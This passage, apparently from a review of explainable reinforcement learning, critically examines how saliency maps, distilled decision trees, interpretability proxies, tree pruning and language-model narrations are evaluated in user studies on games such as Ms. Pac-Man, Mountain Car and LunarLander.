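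A person can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. For example, some Pong agents follow the opponent's paddle. Someone who thinks they follow the ball will still predict their moves almost perfectly in a normal game, but will describe their strategy wrongly and expect them to beat an opponent that stands still. Predicting actions is a good test of understanding only in situations where competing explanations of the agent imply different actions.

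### What a trust rating measures

People rating their trust in an agent can only compare the explanation with their own idea of how to play well, because they can't see what the agent's network computes. A convincing but unfaithful saliency map can therefore raise their trust in an agent that relies on a shortcut. Huber and colleagues warn that user studies alone "might only measure how convincing the saliency maps look", and recommend also testing faithfulness by computer.

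More trust is an improvement only if the agent deserves it. Suppose people watch videos of a robust agent and a flawed one, and give both an average trust rating of 3 out of 5. If saliency maps raise both ratings to 4, people trust the agents more but are no better at telling them apart. If the rating rises to 4 for the robust agent and falls to 2 for the flawed one, the maps have helped, although the overall average is still 3. A study with only one agent can't distinguish these two outcomes.

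### Studies of saliency maps

Huber and colleagues describe two earlier user studies that measured people's trust, satisfaction and mental models (their ideas of how the agent works). Anderson and colleagues tested a perturbation method in 2019. Another 2021 study with Huber as first author tested a method that, like LRP, passes relevance back through the network, and included sanity checks on the maps. Each study used a single type of map, so neither compares what people learn from more and less faithful maps.

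Puri and colleagues instead studied whether their maps help people solve chess puzzles. The maps highlighted the pieces relevant to the program's solution. The study measures how well people solve the puzzles, which a map can improve without explaining the program. Highlighting a rook that is key to a puzzle will help a player regardless of how the program found the move. A faithful map could also fail to help if the program found the move in a way that no person would.

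A useful control would give some participants fake maps, made with an edge detector or from a network with random weights. If people trusted the agent just as much with the fake maps, the rise in trust would not depend on what the network had learned.

### Following a tree over numbered features

Two closely related studies tested whether people can work out a distilled policy's action by hand. In both, the policy is a decision tree over 16 learned summaries of the image, which imitates a PPO agent that plays Ms. Pac-Man. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2026) reports the first study and extends SILVER to Atari games. SILVER is an earlier method that uses Shapley values to fit a simple formula to an agent with two actions. The second study is part of ReShap, by Qian and colleagues.

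The two methods train the tree on very different amounts of data. Qian and Zhao compute Shapley values for states from 1,000 episodes and sort them into nine clusters, one for each action. They then look for a state on the border between each pair of clusters and label it with the network's action. Nine clusters form 36 pairs, so the tree learns from 36 states. ReShap trains its tree on every state that the network visited in 1,000 episodes.

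Qian and Zhao recruited 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, and the ReShap study had 50 participants. In both studies, participants received the tree and the feature values for four states, and worked out which action the tree would choose. The researchers recorded their answers and how long they took, then asked them to rate their trust in the tree from 1 to 5.

One of the questions gives Feature 2 as 6187.522, Feature 4 as 765.015 and Feature 12 as 6892.513. With Qian and Zhao's tree, a participant would answer it like this:

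1. Feature 12 is at most 14173.283, so go left.
2. Feature 4 is at most 2304.729, so go left.
3. Feature 2 is at most 6694.608, so go left and read off the answer, action 7.

Anyone who can compare two numbers can do this, even if they have never seen Ms. Pac-Man. A correct answer shows that a person can follow one path through the tree, but not that they know what the agent is responding to, because Feature 12 has no stated meaning. Someone with a perfect score couldn't say whether the agent avoids ghosts, or what it would do if a ghost moved closer. Both papers acknowledge that the features lack meaning, and suggest that models trained on images and text could help supply it.

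The human study counts an answer as correct if it matches the tree's action, which may differ from the network's. Suppose a participant follows the tree correctly in 95% of states, and the tree agrees with the network in 80%. The participant's errors and the tree's could fall in different states, so the participant's answers might match the network's in only 75% of states. The study measures only how often participants follow the tree correctly.

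The questions printed in the ReShap paper also fit its tree poorly. The tree begins by testing whether Feature 13 is at most 0.81, but the questions give no value for Feature 13. They include values in the thousands, whereas the non-zero features in ReShap's worked examples for Ms. Pac-Man are between about 4 and 13. The questions fit Qian and Zhao's tree much better and were probably carried over from that earlier study. If participants were shown that tree instead of ReShap's, their answers are not evidence about ReShap's tree.

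Qian and Zhao say that their approach substantially improves human understanding of the agent, and Qian and colleagues say that theirs preserves "human comprehensibility and trust". Neither study design includes people who predict the agent's actions without a tree, so neither has a baseline for measuring improvement. Both papers also describe a task in which participants watch paired clips of the network and the tree and rate their trust in each, but they define their trust measure as a rating of the tree alone.

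ReShap's LunarLander task would have been a better test. The agent lands a simulated spacecraft, and the features are physical quantities such as speed and angle. On one path through the PPO agent's tree, the main engine fires if the vertical velocity is at most −0.05, the angular velocity is at most 0.02, and the vertical velocity is at most −0.1. A reader can explain most of this rule as firing the engine to slow a fall, and can judge whether it is sensible. If people followed this tree and the Ms. Pac-Man tree equally accurately, that would be good evidence that accuracy at following a tree doesn't measure understanding.

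### One path or the whole tree

The trees printed in the ReShap paper stop at three levels to keep them legible, but the scores come from the full trees. A reader of a printed tree therefore sees a simpler policy than the one that achieved the reported return.

How much a tree's size matters depends on whether the reader wants to follow one decision or read the whole policy. Cutting a balanced tree from 1,024 leaves to 32 only halves the number of tests in one decision, from 10 to 5, but it reduces the number in the whole policy by a factor of 33.

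Kohler and colleagues (2025) use running time as a proxy for the effort of following one decision, and size in bytes for the effort of reading the whole policy. They wanted measures that don't require people because user studies are expensive and their results depend on the users and the application.

They found that the measures are meaningful only if they first rewrote every policy as plain sequential code. When they measured policies in their original form, as objects from a software library, policies of the same type got almost the same scores whatever their size, because a single command such as `policy.predict(s)` hides all the arithmetic. Those scores contradict studies in which people found larger trees harder to understand.

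One of their examples is a linear policy for Mountain Car. With the variables renamed, it computes three scores and takes the action with the highest:

```
push_left  =  0.969 * position - 30.830 * velocity + 0.575
no_push    = -0.205 * position + 22.592 * velocity - 0.630
push_right = -0.763 * position +  8.237 * velocity + 0.054
```

Suppose the car is near the bottom of the valley, at position −0.5, and is rolling right with a velocity of 0.02. The scores are −0.53, −0.08 and 0.60, so the policy pushes right. If the car is rolling left at the same speed, the scores are 0.71, −0.98 and 0.27, so the policy pushes left. In both cases the policy pushes the car the way it is already rolling, which builds up speed. Someone could do the six multiplications at every step, get every action right and never notice this. The running time and the size in bytes are the same whether or not the reader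 notices.

With the rewritten code, the proxies agree with older user studies in which people found trees easier to understand than formulas. They also reflect Lipton's point about compact networks and very deep trees. Kohler and colleagues found that policies more interpretable by these measures don't always get lower returns and sometimes get higher ones. No type of policy had the best balance of interpretability and return on every task.

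The proxies agree with a few broad findings, but that is only modest support for them, because they leave out much of what makes a policy readable. A processor multiplies by −30.830 about as easily as it compares two numbers, but people find the multiplication harder. Renaming `s[0]` as `position`, as in the code above, makes a program easier to read but larger in bytes. A test on Feature 12 takes as long to run as a test on the height of a ball, though the second is easier to understand.

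### How far can a tree shrink?

Ringer and Tokic measure a tree's interpretability by its number of leaves, and study how much return the tree loses as they prune it. Some pruning doesn't reduce the return, because removing a test that leads to two leaves with the same action doesn't change the policy.

Other cuts do change the policy, and the method that removes rarely visited nodes accepts them only if the return stays high enough. The minimum return at step i is

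R_min = min(max(Rᵢ₋₁ − Δ, Φ), Γ)

where Rᵢ₋₁ is the return of the previous tree, Δ is the largest drop allowed in one step, Φ is an absolute floor, and Γ is the original return minus Δ. Suppose the original tree scores 200, Δ is 20 and Φ is 120. The first pruned tree must score at least 180. If it scores exactly 180, the next needs only 160, and so on down to 120. A series of small, acceptable losses can therefore add up to a large one.

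On most tasks, the return declined as the tree shrank and then fell sharply beyond a certain point. The results for the version of the landing task with continuous engine control are less tidy:

| Leaves | Average return | Reported variation |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | ± 95.5 |
| 654 | 219.0 | ± 125.5 |
| 116 | 137.9 | ± 164.4 |
| 32 | 206.4 | ± 91.0 |
| 29 | 185.3 | ± 130.5 |

The 32-leaf tree scored much higher than the 116-leaf tree it was pruned from. Perhaps pruning removed harmful branches, which Ringer and Tokic suggest is why it sometimes improved returns on other tasks. But the scores vary so much that some of the difference may be noise, and picking the best small tree after seeing the scores would make the trade-off look better than it is.

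Ringer and Tokic acknowledge that the number of leaves may be a poor measure of readability, since a larger tree with clear features can be easier to understand than a smaller one without them. They call for user studies to test this. Because their method targets rarely visited nodes first, the tree is more likely to omit unusual behaviour that the network still has.

### Having a language model narrate the tree

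If a path through a tree is hard to interpret, a language model could put it into words. Qian and colleagues tried this with ReShap, using a model such as Gemini 2.5 Pro to write the text. In one of their examples, the text says that the agent took action 7 because Feature 13 was above its threshold while Features 7 and 11 were below theirs. This repeats the path and is no easier to understand. The text adds that the agent regards the situation as highly certain, because 99.7% of the training states in that leaf had action 7. That percentage measures how uniform the leaf is, not how certain the agent is, since the network might give action 7 only a slightly higher probability than the alternatives in each of those states.

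Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) make a more careful attempt in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*. They distil a policy into a tree with DAgger, extract the path for the current state, and turn it into text. They give this text, a description of the task and some examples to a language model, which writes an explanation.

Their main task is a simulated rescue on a grid, where an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. The agents follow hand-written rules, so the researchers know what each agent is trying to do. A "Rescue" agent clears rubble or treats victims as soon as it can, while a "Search" agent explores every room first. The researchers can therefore check whether an explanation is true, which is rarely possible with a neural policy. Using hand-written rules also means the experiment doesn't test how much a neural policy's behaviour would change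 when the policy is copied into a tree.

An expert checked explanations written by GPT-4 by hand, with 20 explanations for each combination of method, behaviour and type of state. The most revealing states were ambiguous ones, where a Rescue agent and a Search agent would take the same action now but different actions next:

| What GPT-4 received | Correct strategy, Rescue agent | Correct strategy, Search agent | Correct goal, Search agent |
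|---|---|---|---|
| Path through the tree | 90% | 90% | 35% |
| Recorded states and actions | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Neither | 70% | 0% | 0% |

Without the path, GPT-4 tended to assume that an agent on a rescue mission goes straight to the rescue, which is plausible but right for only one of the two agents. Adding the path corrected this assumption, but GPT-4 still usually got the Search agent's specific goal wrong in these states. When the Search agent was one step from its goal, explanations based on the path named the goal correctly 70% of the time, compared with 95% for those based on recorded states and 90% for those based on neither. This contradicts the paper's statement that the path did better in every case except a Rescue agent with a distant goal.

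Zhang and colleagues then tested the explanations on 29 people. The participants watched part of an agent's route and predicted its next action, then read an explanation and predicted again. The explanations came from the language model, a human expert, or a template that spelled out the path. The odds of a correct prediction with the language model's path-based explanations were 4.0 times as high as with no explanation, 14 times as high as with its explanations based on recorded states, and 18 times as high as with the template. The difference between the path-based explanations and the expert's was not statistically significant.

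These ratios suggest that the two weaker kinds of explanation were worse than none. If people were right half the time without an explanation, the ratios imply they would be right about 80% of the time with the language model's account of the path, 22% with its account of recorded states, and 18% with the template. Zhang and colleagues did not set out to test this, so it needs confirming, but the template's result is a reason for caution about using decision trees as explanations. The template contained the same path that the language model used. A path gives the reasons for the current action, but predicting the next one requires inferring what the agent is trying to achieve. The language model's text apparently helped people do that, while the template's bare list of tests did not.

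People's preferences did not match how much the explanations helped them. Participants clearly preferred the language model's account of the path over the template. But they showed no significant preference between that account and the model's account of recorded states, although they predicted far worse with the account of recorded states. In interviews, some said they had noticed that an explanation didn't fit the agent's strategy but still liked it as much or more, because it could have been true of another agent.

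The participants also marked statements they thought were false. Their marks had no statistically significant relationship with which statements were actually false, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that people can't reliably detect such errors. The data are too limited to establish this, because the odds ratio between real and suspected errors was 1.6, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.26 to 10. Participants could have been quite good at spotting errors or unable to spot them at all. Until a larger study resolves this, it would be unwise to rely on readers to catch a narrator's mistakes.
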